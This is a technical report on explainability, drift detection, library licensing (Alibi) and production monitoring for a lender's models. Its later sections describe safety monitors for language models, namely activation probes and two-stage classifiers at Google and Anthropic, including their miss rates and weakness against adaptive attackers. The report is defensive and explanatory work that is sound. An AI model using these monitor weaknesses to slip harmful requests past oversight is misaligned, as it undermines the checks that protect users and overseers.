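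*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested whether explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. In those cases, participants solving visual puzzles were right 33.67% of the time both before and after they saw an explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The results were too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

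Explanations do sometimes help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. All three types of explanation made people more accurate at spotting deceptive text, but explanations made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations added little to what people could already see. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. A lender could do this cheaply by finding out which applications its loan officers misjudge before it buys or builds an explainer.

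Feedback on users' performance may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies that gave participants such feedback. Loan officers get it months or years after a decision, so they have little chance to learn when an explanation is misleading.

### Faults that explanations have revealed

The evidence is more favourable for engineers looking for faults. Lee and colleagues trained image classifiers on shapes against textured backgrounds. When the background gave no clue to the label, 94–96% of the attribution in one type of network fell on the shape. When the background did predict the label, the share fell to 50–53%, correctly indicating that the network had learned a shortcut. In a second type of network, the share fell less, from 68–71% to 49–58%, so an engineer might have missed the difference.

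One of the cybersecurity analysts saw the highlighted words and asked whether the model should be using "def" and "print", which are common in Python code. The facial-expression engineers in Bhatt's study similarly learned that their cheek detector relied on the mouth.

The same approach can reveal a *data leak*, where the training data contain information that will not be available at prediction time. Suppose the lender's table has a column for letters from debt collectors, which borrowers receive only after they default. The model would look very accurate in tests but fail on new applicants. A large attribution for that column would expose the leak.

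Engineers can use an imperfect explainer for this because they can check what it suggests. They can look up when the column was filled in, remove it and retrain the model. A false lead wastes an afternoon. An applicant who receives a wrong reason for a refusal can't run these checks and may spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, heard much the same from 15 experts in explainability and certification, whom they recruited through their own networks. The experts valued explanations for finding biases and failures during development but expected them to contribute little to certification. Certification requires complete and correct information about a system, and finding no fault in the explanations an engineer checks does not prove that the model has none.

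## Licences, maintenance and the choice of library

A lender must pay to run a current release of Alibi alongside a live credit model. Seldon released both Alibi libraries under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, until 22 January 2024, when it announced that all future releases would come under the source-available Business Source License 1.1 (Seldon, 2024). The Seldon Core platform moved to the same licence, while MLServer stayed under Apache 2.0.

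Seldon's stated reasons were that the value of Core and Alibi was "no longer commensurate with the licensing and pricing model" and that it wanted to make it harder for others to profit from its work.

### What the licence allows

According to Seldon's *Licensing FAQs*, anyone may copy, change and redistribute Alibi's code, and may use it free of charge in development, testing and staging (a pre-production environment). Modified versions must stay under the same licence. Production use requires a subscription, and subscribers need a separate agreement to build Alibi into a product they sell. Non-profit educational institutions may use it in production free of charge, provided they do not sell it or anything that includes it.

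Seldon defines production by the status of the model, not by where Alibi runs. That makes the licence stricter than it may look:

| Use | Free? |
|---|---|
| Validating a credit model before launch | Yes |
| Explaining a live model's refusals overnight | No |
| Studying a live model's mistakes in a notebook | Probably not |
| A non-profit university running a model for its own students | Yes |
| The same university selling a service that includes Alibi | No |

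Each version returns to Apache 2.0 four years after its release. The dates below follow from that rule and from the change logs.

| Version | Released | Apache 2.0 from |
|---|---|---|
| Alibi Explain 0.9.4 | 7 July 2023 | Already |
| Alibi Explain 0.9.5 | 22 January 2024 | 22 January 2028 |
| Alibi Explain 0.9.6 | 18 April 2024 | 18 April 2028 |
| Alibi Detect 0.11.4 | 7 July 2023 | Already |
| Alibi Detect 0.12.0 | 17 April 2024 | 17 April 2028 |
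| Alibi Detect 0.13.0 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2029 |

Alibi Explain 0.9.4 and Alibi Detect 0.11.4 are the last versions that a lender can run in production without paying. The announcement covered only future releases, and the permissions in Apache 2.0 are irrevocable. Seldon's FAQ page has a question about software obtained under the old licence, but the answer is "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text. A cautious lender should keep a copy of the licence file that came with its version.

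Product descriptions are a poor guide to licensing. According to the FAQ, Seldon no longer calls Alibi open source, but its enterprise platform documentation still did in March 2026. MLServer's licence allows free production use, but its explainer package runs Alibi, and Alibi's own licence still applies.

### Alibi Explain since 2024

Alibi Explain has had no new release since version 0.9.6 in April 2024, which was still Seldon's latest version on the Python Package Index on 23 November 2026. The only later entry on piwheels' *alibi* page is a pre-release from the same day as 0.9.6.

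Alibi's development slowed before the licence change. Seldon's change log (2024) lists five releases in 2022, five in 2023 and two in 2024. The last new explainers, permutation importance and partial-dependence importance, were added in January 2023. A lender that stays on the free version 0.9.4 therefore still has all thirteen explainers and mainly misses bug fixes and support for newer packages.

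Those fixes matter because the packages that Alibi depends on keep changing. Version 3.0 of spaCy, a text-processing library, broke Alibi's anchors for text when it came out in 2021. Version 1.24 of NumPy, Python's basic numerical library, caused errors that Seldon fixed in March 2023. NumPy 2.0 followed in June 2024, two months after Alibi Explain's last release.

Some past fixes to Alibi corrected the explanations themselves. Before version 0.5.6, the explainer for tabular anchors computed coverage incorrectly, and version 0.9.2 fixed another fault that altered coverage during the search. Version 0.9.0 removed misleading claims about accumulated local effects from the documentation. If similar errors remain in 0.9.6, users will have to find and fix them themselves.

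The newest Python version in the change log is 3.11, from 2022. Alibi Explain also puts upper limits on the versions of other packages: 2.15.0 for TensorFlow, 0.44.0 for SHAP and 0.60.0 for Numba, which speeds up numerical code. Because Alibi wraps the SHAP package, its users miss any later fixes to SHAP.

A team can work around the limits by running Alibi in its own container, an isolated bundle of software with specific versions. This suits designs that run the explainer as a separate service. But a container with old packages may have security holes that newer versions have fixed, and a bank's security team may reject it.

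According to Ecosyste.ms' *alibi* page, the project had 155 open issues in September 2025 and was still receiving changes. The page also records 30 pull requests (proposed code changes) over a twelve-month period ending around mid-2025. Bots submitted 22 of them, and Seldon merged seven of the 30. Janis Klaise had made 333 of the project's 581 commits (saved changes) by about 2023. Commits are a crude measure of work, but a project that relies so heavily on one developer is vulnerable if that person leaves.

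### Alibi Detect since 2024

Alibi Detect is better maintained. Version 0.13.0 came out in December 2025, 20 months after 0.12.0. A draft of its change log (Seldon, 2024) lists support for Python 3.12 and newer versions of TensorFlow. According to the draft, detectors saved in an older format need a special setting before they will load, so a lender should test its saved detectors before upgrading. Ecosyste.ms counted 141 open issues in September 2025, before the 0.13.0 release.

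Few users seem to have stayed with 0.11.4, the last free version of Seldon's Alibi Detect package. In one recent quarter, it made up 0.3% of the package's downloads, while the three versions under the new licence made up about 94%. Nearly half were of 0.11.5, the first of these. Automated tests account for some of the downloads, and the figures do not separate production use from free use. Even so, some teams may have upgraded without noticing the change. A company can check whether it has done so by searching its deployed software for Alibi Detect 0.11.5 or later and Alibi Explain 0.9.5 or later.

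### TrueFoundry's purchase of Seldon

TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running and governing AI systems, announced on 24 June 2026 that it had bought Seldon. According to SiliconANGLE's *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI* (2026), the companies did not disclose the price. Seldon had raised about $33 million since 2014.

A month later, TrueFoundry's chief executive said the company had bought Seldon's "business and customers". In *TrueFoundry + Seldon*, Bajaj (2026) promised those customers continued support while they adopt TrueFoundry's platform. TrueFoundry seems to be planning to move them to its own product rather than develop Seldon's.

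Neither account mentions Alibi, though SiliconANGLE lists Seldon Core and monitoring among the things TrueFoundry gained. Before paying for Alibi, a lender should get written answers about who now owns the code, who can sell a production licence and who will fix faults. The sale does not revoke the licence on published versions, so 0.9.6 should still become free in April 2028. By then it will be four years old and, without further maintenance, may be hard to run alongside current software.

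### Limits for PyTorch users

Alibi constrains Python and package versions, and some of its explainers also depend on the framework behind the model. Four of the thirteen need TensorFlow, which users have had to install separately since version 0.7.0.

| Alibi method | Use with a PyTorch model |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Not possible |
| Basic counterfactuals, prototype counterfactuals, the Contrastive Explanation Method | Only as a black box, and TensorFlow is still necessary |
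| Counterfactuals by reinforcement learning, similar training cases | Direct support |
| Anchors for tables, KernelSHAP, partial dependence, accumulated local effects, permutation importance | Possible through a prediction function |

The black-box route in the second row can be slow because the explainer estimates gradients from many predictions. A PyTorch team would do better to use Captum for Integrated Gradients and Alibi's reinforcement-learning method for counterfactuals.

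Seldon says Alibi Detect's drift detectors can run on either TensorFlow or PyTorch. KeOps, an optional engine for computing maximum mean discrepancy, needs a C++ compiler and Nvidia's CUDA tools, and Alibi's documentation lists official support only for Linux.

### Technical trouble with other explainers

A team that left Alibi would still face problems like these. In *From Questions to Insights*, Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025) sorted 663 Stack Overflow questions about explanation methods, most of which concerned SHAP and LIME. They then asked 52 practitioners to rate how severe each kind of problem was and to name the one that affected them most.

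| Problem | Share of questions | Questions with no answer | Rated highly or extremely severe, out of 52 | Affected them most, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the explainer to a model or application | 31% | 50% | 22 | 10 |
| Plots | 30% | 36% | 12 | 3 |
| Compatibility with other software | 20% | 41% | 20 | 4 |
| Installation | 8% | 35% | 20 | 6 |
| Speed, memory and related faults | 7% | 44% | 10 | 5 |
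| Explainers that disagree | 2% | 21% | 25 | 19 |
| Data formats | 2% | 70% | 13 | 3 |

In a typical compatibility problem, SHAP's tree explainer rejects a model that combines several others. Some installation questions were about failures in automated build systems and conflicts with NumPy.

Disagreement between explainers accounts for only 14 of the 663 questions, but more practitioners named it as their main problem than any other. Roy and colleagues suggest that people deal with technical errors first and notice the disagreement once the software works. Programmers probably also use the site mainly for questions with precise answers, such as how to fix an error, and there is often no precise answer to which explanation is right. The number of forum questions about a problem is therefore a poor measure of how serious it is.

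The survey has weaknesses. Roy and colleagues recruited 39 of the 52 respondents through Facebook groups and LinkedIn, and the other 13 through contacts and referrals. Nineteen were academics, and 18 had at most two years' experience with machine learning. Still, only four of the 52 called explanation methods easy to use. The most popular improvements were better documentation, which 29 strongly favoured, and clearer guidance on good practice, which 25 strongly favoured.

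Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the black box*, analysed 999 questions from Stack Overflow and two related forums on AI and data science:

| Category | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | 38% |
| Interpreting features | 20% |
| Visualisation | 14% |
| Analysing models | 14% |
| Concepts and applications | 7% |
| Managing data | 6% |

Both studies find that much of the difficulty is in getting the software to work at all. They both draw on Stack Overflow questions about much the same tools, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate sources. The finding is consistent with the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which far more people had trouble fitting a method into their existing work than finding an implementation.

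In the second study, 94% of questions about library compatibility and versions had no accepted answer. However, Sayyadnejad and colleagues sorted questions into these detailed topics by hand, using a sample of fewer than 300. Judging by the percentages, this topic contained just 17 questions, 16 of which had no accepted answer. A question can also have a good answer that the asker never marked as accepted.

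The ranking of tools by difficulty needs similar care:

| Tool | Questions | Without an accepted answer | Median hours to an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALEX | 20 | 80% | 222 |
| LIME | 110 | 85% | 44 |
| AIF360, a fairness library | 13 | 46% | 70 |
| SHAP | 500 | 70% | 15 |
| ELI5 | 28 | 57% | 27 |
| Yellowbrick, a plotting library | 73 | 63% | 15 |

DALEX, a library for examining and comparing models, ranks as the hardest tool by a wide margin, but its median time of 222 hours to an accepted answer is based on only four answers. The comparison between SHAP and LIME is more reliable because both have many questions. People who asked about SHAP got an accepted answer more often than those who asked about LIME, and about three times as fast.

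Alibi is missing from the table. Sayyadnejad and colleagues ranked explanation packages by GitHub stars, and Alibi came eleventh with 2,123, compared with 19,819 for SHAP. But Alibi had no tag of its own on the three forums, and neither did Captum, InterpretML, AIX360 or OmniXAI. A developer is therefore less likely to find an existing solution to an Alibi error than to a SHAP error. This is an advantage of SHAP, though it has no bearing on whether SHAP's explanations are correct.

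### Choosing a library

None of the main alternatives replaces everything in Alibi. The table compares them by task, and a team may need two or three.

| Library | Main use | Difference from Alibi |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature attributions for many kinds of model, with a fast method for trees | Supplies Alibi's Shapley values, but has no anchors or counterfactuals |
| Captum | Explaining neural networks in PyTorch | Has Integrated Gradients for PyTorch, but is tied to that framework |
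| InterpretML | Readable models and post-hoc explanations | Its best-known method means replacing the served model |
| AIX360 | A broad set of explanation methods | Closest to Alibi's range in 2021, but some methods need old packages |
| DALEX | Examining and comparing models in Python or R | Works in R, but has few public answers to technical questions |
| OmniXAI | Many explanation methods behind one interface | Smaller following, with 661 GitHub stars to Alibi's 2,123 |
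| TrustyAI | Explanation, fairness and drift for served models | Adds fairness tools and combines tasks that Alibi splits between two libraries |
| PyOD | Outlier detection | Has far more outlier detectors than Alibi Detect, but none for drift or adversarial inputs |
| Evidently | Reports and tests on data quality, drift and performance | Adds dashboards and alerts, but its default alarm waits until half the columns drift |
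| NannyML | Estimating accuracy before labels arrive | Does a job that Alibi Detect does not, but misses changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes |

Like Alibi, IBM's AIX360 has old dependencies. A May 2024 copy of its setup file requires the data library pandas below version 2.0 for one set of methods, and Numba no newer than 0.56. The file lists AIX360's licence as Apache 2.0.

Before adopting any of these libraries, a team should read the licence of the exact version it will install and check the date of the latest release. A general list of libraries is not enough, because it may not reflect licence changes. For example, Sayyadnejad and colleagues include Alibi among the most popular open-source packages in a paper published more than a year after Seldon changed Alibi's licence.

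A lender that already runs Alibi in production but uses only its SHAP explainers can call the SHAP package directly, which removes both the licence problem and the limit on SHAP versions. A lender that uses counterfactuals could test DiCE, though it is slower than Alibi's generator. Ordinary drift tests on tabular data are easy to replace with Evidently. The online detectors with a calibrated false alarm rate and the context-aware drift test would be harder to replace, because Seldon's own researchers developed them.

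If the lender needs anchors, it can stay on version 0.9.4 and maintain its own copy, which Apache 2.0 allows. Its engineers would have to write their own fixes, because any code they copied from later versions would be under the newer licence. This plan is reasonable for one explainer in a separate service but poor for a small team that uses all thirteen explainers.

Before switching, the lender should run both libraries on the same set of past applications. Two SHAP explainers with the same background data should agree closely, so a large difference points to a faulty setting or too few samples. The lender also needs to set new thresholds for drift detection, because Evidently's distances and Alibi's p-values measure different things. It should keep the old container until applicants can no longer ask for reasons for the decisions explained with it.

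## Explaining and monitoring language models in production

Suppose the lender adds an assistant, a large language model that answers applicants' questions by looking up the lender's policy documents. An applicant asks how long a missed payment will count against them, and the assistant answers six years, although the current policy is three. Alibi is little help in finding out why, because its explainers require a model that returns a class or a number, and the assistant returns a paragraph.

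A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Explainers therefore usually take the response as fixed and explain its log-probability:

log P(response) = Σₜ log P(token t, given the prompt and the tokens before t)

If a response has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.4. An explainer can remove part of the prompt and measure how far this probability falls.

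Input length is a bigger obstacle. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) studied failures of an *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks by using other software. The agent's inputs averaged 12,374 tokens. With the SHAP package's default settings, KernelSHAP would need 26,796 altered versions of such an input, or about 332 million tokens. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, one explanation would cost $332. Treating the input as 20 passages cuts this to 2,088 versions and about $26. Leaving out one passage at a time takes only 21 runs, including one on the original input, and costs 26 cents.

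White-box methods need far fewer runs, but a company that rents a hosted model usually receives its text but not its gradients. If the provider also withholds token probabilities, an explainer has to compare the wording of the responses.

### Attribution with Captum

Captum, the PyTorch library, added support for language models in version 0.7. The user chooses which parts of the prompt count as features, what replaces them, and which response to explain (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*).

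An example prompt for Captum says that Dave lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and is a lawyer, and asks the model to complete a list of his interests. Replacing only the token "Palm" would produce a city that does not exist, so the user can define the whole city name as one feature and replace it with "Seattle". Captum can also group features that belong together, such as a city and its state, or draw replacements from a list.

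Miglani and colleagues used Shapley value sampling to explain a language model's response, "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". The city in the prompt had an attribution of 1.08 for golf on a log scale, meaning it roughly tripled the probability of golf. The name "Dave" and the pronoun "His" both made golf more likely and cooking less likely, a sign that the model associates these hobbies with gender.

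In a second test, a model received four correctly labeled film reviews as examples and had to classify a clearly positive review. All four examples lowered the probability of "Positive", and the one positive example lowered it most. An engineer could use this result to choose better examples, though it comes from a single prompt.

Captum also offers gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients. Because tokens are discrete, Captum attributes the output to the dimensions of each token's embedding and adds up the values for each token. Its black-box options are feature ablation, LIME, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling.

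### Tracing an answer to its sources

For the lender's assistant, the natural features are the retrieved documents. *Context attribution* scores each document or sentence by its contribution to the response. The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes each source in turn and measures how the response changes. It fails when two sources contain the same information. If two old documents both give the period as six years, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero.

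*ContextCite* (2024) removes random combinations of sources instead:

1. Split the context into sources, such as sentences.
2. Create several versions of the prompt, each with a random selection of sources missing.
3. Compute the probability of the original response for each version.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability, on a rescaled axis, from which sources were present. Its coefficients are the scores.

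Suppose the rescaled figure is 1 if at least one of the two old documents is present and 0 if neither is. A plain linear fit over the four possible combinations gives each document a coefficient of 0.5. ContextCite uses a fit that favours zero coefficients, so it can work with few versions when only a few sources matter. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by scoring groups of sources first and by substituting a smaller model, which makes the results somewhat less faithful.

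Both methods miss what the model learned in training. If the model already associates missed payments with six years, it may give that answer whatever the documents contain, and no source will score highly. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) had this problem when it removed the top-ranked sentences to test whether the output changed, because models could still write plausible text from memory. A low score for every document is therefore useful evidence that the assistant did not rely on the policy it retrieved.

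The model's own earlier words also complicate explanation. If the assistant writes "Under our 2021 policy" and then "six years", the second phrase depends heavily on the first, so an explainer may give most of the credit to text that the model wrote itself. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that this correctly explains the next token but does not show how the prompt influenced the response. Users have to decide which of the two they want to explain.

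Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the influence back through the earlier words. In this example, their method would trace "six years" to "2021 policy", and that phrase to the old policy document. It improved the faithfulness scores of existing context attribution methods by an average of up to 40%.

### Cost and faithfulness of newer methods

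*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a white-box method that avoids running the model once per source. It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens under study masked. One backward pass then divides the difference in log-probability among those tokens.

DeltaTrace divides the measured difference among the tokens using the average slope between the two runs, because an ordinary gradient describes only tiny changes. For example, if an output is a² and a rises from 0 to 3, the output rises by 9. The gradient at 3 is 6, which would give a rise of 18, while the average slope is 3, which gives exactly 9. DeltaTrace applies similar rules to every operation in the network, so the attributions add up to the measured difference. Positive values mark tokens that support the response, and negative values mark tokens that oppose it.

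Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The table covers 48 questions that require combining several facts. The middle column is the number of questions for which the top-ranked sentences, up to 30% of the text, included every supporting fact. The last column is a deletion score (lower is better).

| Method | Questions with all evidence found, out of 48 | Deletion score |
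|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 17 | 0.133 |
| ReAGent | 17 | 0.145 |
| Context length probing | 31 | 0.101 |
| Information flow routes | 41 | 0.075 |
| AttnLRP | 42 | 0.155 |
| FlashTrace | 36 | 0.033 |
| DeltaTrace | 41 | 0.028 |

AttnLRP found the evidence most often but had the worst deletion score. The two scores measure different things, since the sentences a person marks as evidence need not be the ones the model used. DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on ten of the 13 tasks, but the deletion test favours it to some extent because the test and DeltaTrace mask tokens with the same end-of-text marker.

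Anyone who has the weights can run these explanations with modest time and memory. DeltaTrace explained 16 examples in a total of 11.4 seconds, using up to 18.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 gigabytes for FlashTrace.

Older methods can do badly on long text. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients and attention-based scores often had low or even negative results on one faithfulness measure. However, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can score better on such measures merely because its attributions lead the test to keep more of the input. The paper's own measures keep the same expected amount for every method.

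Agent failures are harder still to explain. Tan and colleagues asked why a model chose a wrong token over a better one. To analyse a failure cleanly, they needed to find the first wrong token and an alternative that would put the model back on course. Only 17% of the 300 agent failures (about 51) met this standard. In most of those, the attributions showed a recognisable pattern, which was usually that relevant words had too little weight. In an example from a test of instruction-following, a small model used a comma after being told not to, and the word "commas" had barely affected its choice.

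Masking about two highly ranked tokens was enough on average to reverse the wrong choice, so the attributions can help an engineer rewrite a prompt. But people had to interpret each case by hand, many mathematical errors remained unexplained, and every model had fewer than 8 billion parameters.

### Drift in text embeddings

The drift tests described earlier can compare the embeddings of recent prompts with those of a reference sample. This can show, for example, that applicants have started asking about mortgages.

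A classifier-based test can easily miss a small new topic. Suppose 5% of recent prompts concern a product that did not exist before. Even a classifier that recognises all of those prompts can only guess which sample the rest came from. On 1,000 unseen prompts, half from each sample, it would classify about 525 correctly, just short of the 527 needed to raise an alarm. Grouping prompts by topic and counting each group would make the change much easier to see.

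Other changes matter to the lender but barely affect the embeddings:

- A policy changes from six years to three. Applicants ask the same questions, and the old answer is now wrong.
- The provider updates the hosted model. The prompts stay the same while the responses change, so the team has to embed the responses too.
- A prompt mentions £120,000 instead of £12,000. Many embeddings mostly reflect the topic, so the two prompts may look nearly identical.

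The opposite error occurs when the team updates the embedding network. Every embedding then changes, so the detector raises an alarm even if applicants are asking the same questions as before. The team has to re-embed the reference sample with the new version. It should also embed only the applicant's words, because long instructions repeated in every prompt can make all the embeddings look alike.

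### Traces, scores and stated reasoning

Most teams start by recording what the system does. A *tracing* tool, such as Langfuse or Arize Phoenix, stores each step of a request: the prompt, the retrieved documents, the calls to other software, the responses, and the time and cost of each step. *Output scoring* rates the result. The score can come from a fixed rule, a person or a second language model that checks, for instance, whether an answer agrees with the retrieved documents.

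For the six-year answer, the trace might show that the search returned a policy from 2021, and a scorer might mark the answer as wrong. That is often enough for the team to fix the fault by removing the old document. It does not establish that the document caused the answer, since the model might have produced the same answer without it. To find out, the team has to use the exact prompt preserved in the trace to rerun the request without the document, which is a leave-one-out attribution.

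The trace may also contain reasoning that the model generated before its answer. This reasoning influences the answer, because the model generates each token based on the earlier ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues list such reasoning among current explanation methods, but it can omit something that affected the answer or include a reason that made no difference.

The lender can test a stated reason the same way it tests a document. Suppose the assistant recommends refusing an applicant and cites only high debt. If changing the postcode reverses the recommendation, the stated reasoning was incomplete. If lowering the debt leaves the recommendation unchanged, the stated reason was probably not decisive. Without such a test, an engineer can use the reasoning as a lead, but the lender can't safely base a refusal notice on it.

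### How an activation probe works

Some monitoring tools read the model's internal values instead of its words. An *activation probe* is a small classifier trained on these values, called activations, to detect a property such as a harmful request. A simple probe works as follows:

1. Collect prompts with labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless".
2. Run each through the language model and save the activations at one layer. Each token has a list of numbers, often thousands long.
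3. Train a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The language model itself does not change.
4. In production, compute the same sum for each new prompt and combine the scores of its tokens.
5. If the result is above a threshold, block the request or send it for a closer check.

Suppose a token has only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.82.

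A probe takes very little compute to run because the language model has already computed the activations. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), tens to hundreds of labelled examples can be enough for training, and those examples are almost always synthetic. A probe can flag a prompt as harmful, but it does not explain why the model responded as it did.

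### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in production to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which used the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms are a serious concern because harmful requests can closely resemble ordinary programming and security questions.

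Long inputs were the main difficulty, because a simple probe averages the scores of all tokens and can miss a short harmful passage. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 4 each and all other tokens score −2. The average is 3 in a 60-token prompt but almost exactly −2 in a 900,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues instead compute a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and take the highest result, which is 4 in both cases.

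The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which was prompted to classify the requests. "Attention" probes learn which tokens to weight more heavily.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmful prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.05% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 10.1% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
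| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 0.7% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The weighted error covers all nine test sets and counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The windowed probe, trained only on short prompts, did almost as well as the one trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. According to the paper's text, one probe outperformed every language model, but in its results Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than the probe, 2.04% compared with 2.50%.

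Probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier. The best arrangement used a probe to decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model, Flash. This gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

The probes still make many mistakes. A false alarm rate of 0.7% means 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts, which is one reason to have a second check. The windowed probe missed 26% of harmful conversations with several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They tested only what users send, not what the model writes.

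### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's system also monitors the response as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) uses a probe to screen every exchange for dangerous information, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Flagged exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model classifier. Because the first stage only passes exchanges on, it can be fairly sensitive without refusing many legitimate users.

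The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd token cannot trigger an alarm. The full system used over 40 times less compute than a single large classifier that reads every exchange, and eight times less than a two-stage system without probes. Probes and language model classifiers also seem to detect different things, since combining them worked better than using either alone.

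In a *shadow deployment*, where the system read production traffic without acting on it, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. An earlier version had flagged 0.38%. The lower rate means fewer interruptions for users, but it does not show how many flags were correct.

The companies that built these two systems run their own models and evaluated the systems themselves. A lender that rents a hosted model cannot add a probe, because it never receives the activations. It would have to run an open-weight model itself or use a classifier that reads the text.

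### What keeps other tools in the laboratory

Researchers usually read activations with libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight, which let them record or change a model's internal values at chosen points. Khatri (2026) argues in *Undercurrent* that these libraries suit experiments better than live traffic. A live service processes tokens from many users in the same step, and the mix changes at every step, so a monitor has to work out which activations belong to which request. It also needs a time limit and a rule for what happens if a probe fails. Nnsight can work with vLLM, a popular engine for serving language models, but stopping one request based on a probe's output requires custom code.

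Input length is another limit. Tan and colleagues note that TransformerLens defaults to 2,048 tokens for the Qwen3 models, about a sixth of their average agent input.

Khatri's company, Wrynx, has released an open-source library, also called Undercurrent, to fill this gap. Its probes can either run before the next token, where they can stop the response, or run separately without delaying it. On a laptop processor with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, eight probes that run before the next token added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7%. Khatri makes no claim about graphics processors, where each token takes much less time and the percentage could be larger. The library's vLLM support is experimental and has been tested with only one model worker, so it is not yet proven for a busy service.

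Moving a probe into production can also introduce errors. In some models, vLLM stores the value that a probe needs as two separate parts, and a monitor that reads only the first will give the probe the wrong numbers without any error message. Small numerical differences seem less dangerous. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found that those reading a prompt still worked when the batch size or numerical precision changed. When the model generates text, however, such differences can change which token it writes, so the probe reads a different response.

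*Sparse autoencoders* have had more attention from researchers. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection:

activation ≈ constant + Σₖ strengthₖ × patternₖ

A sparse autoencoder gives most patterns a strength of zero for any given token. Researchers look at the texts that activate a pattern and give it a name, such as "legal language". Unlike a probe, which needs labels for a property chosen in advance, a sparse autoencoder can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers and found that 31% concerned concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders.

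Despite that interest, sparse autoencoders are not practical for routine monitoring. Tan and colleagues write that circuit-tracing methods built on them need a lot of computation, are usually restricted to short prompts and depend on experts to interpret the results. The autoencoders also need separate training for each model, so a team would have to train new ones whenever it replaced the model. Participants interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues mainly wanted explanations that were faithful and simple, and a list of hundreds of patterns with approximate names would probably be hard to present as either.

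A probe can overcome these practical problems and still add nothing to a monitor that uses the text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proposes a fair test for agents. It compares a monitor given only the visible history, one given only activations, and one given both. If the third does no better than the first, the team doesn't need to read activations.
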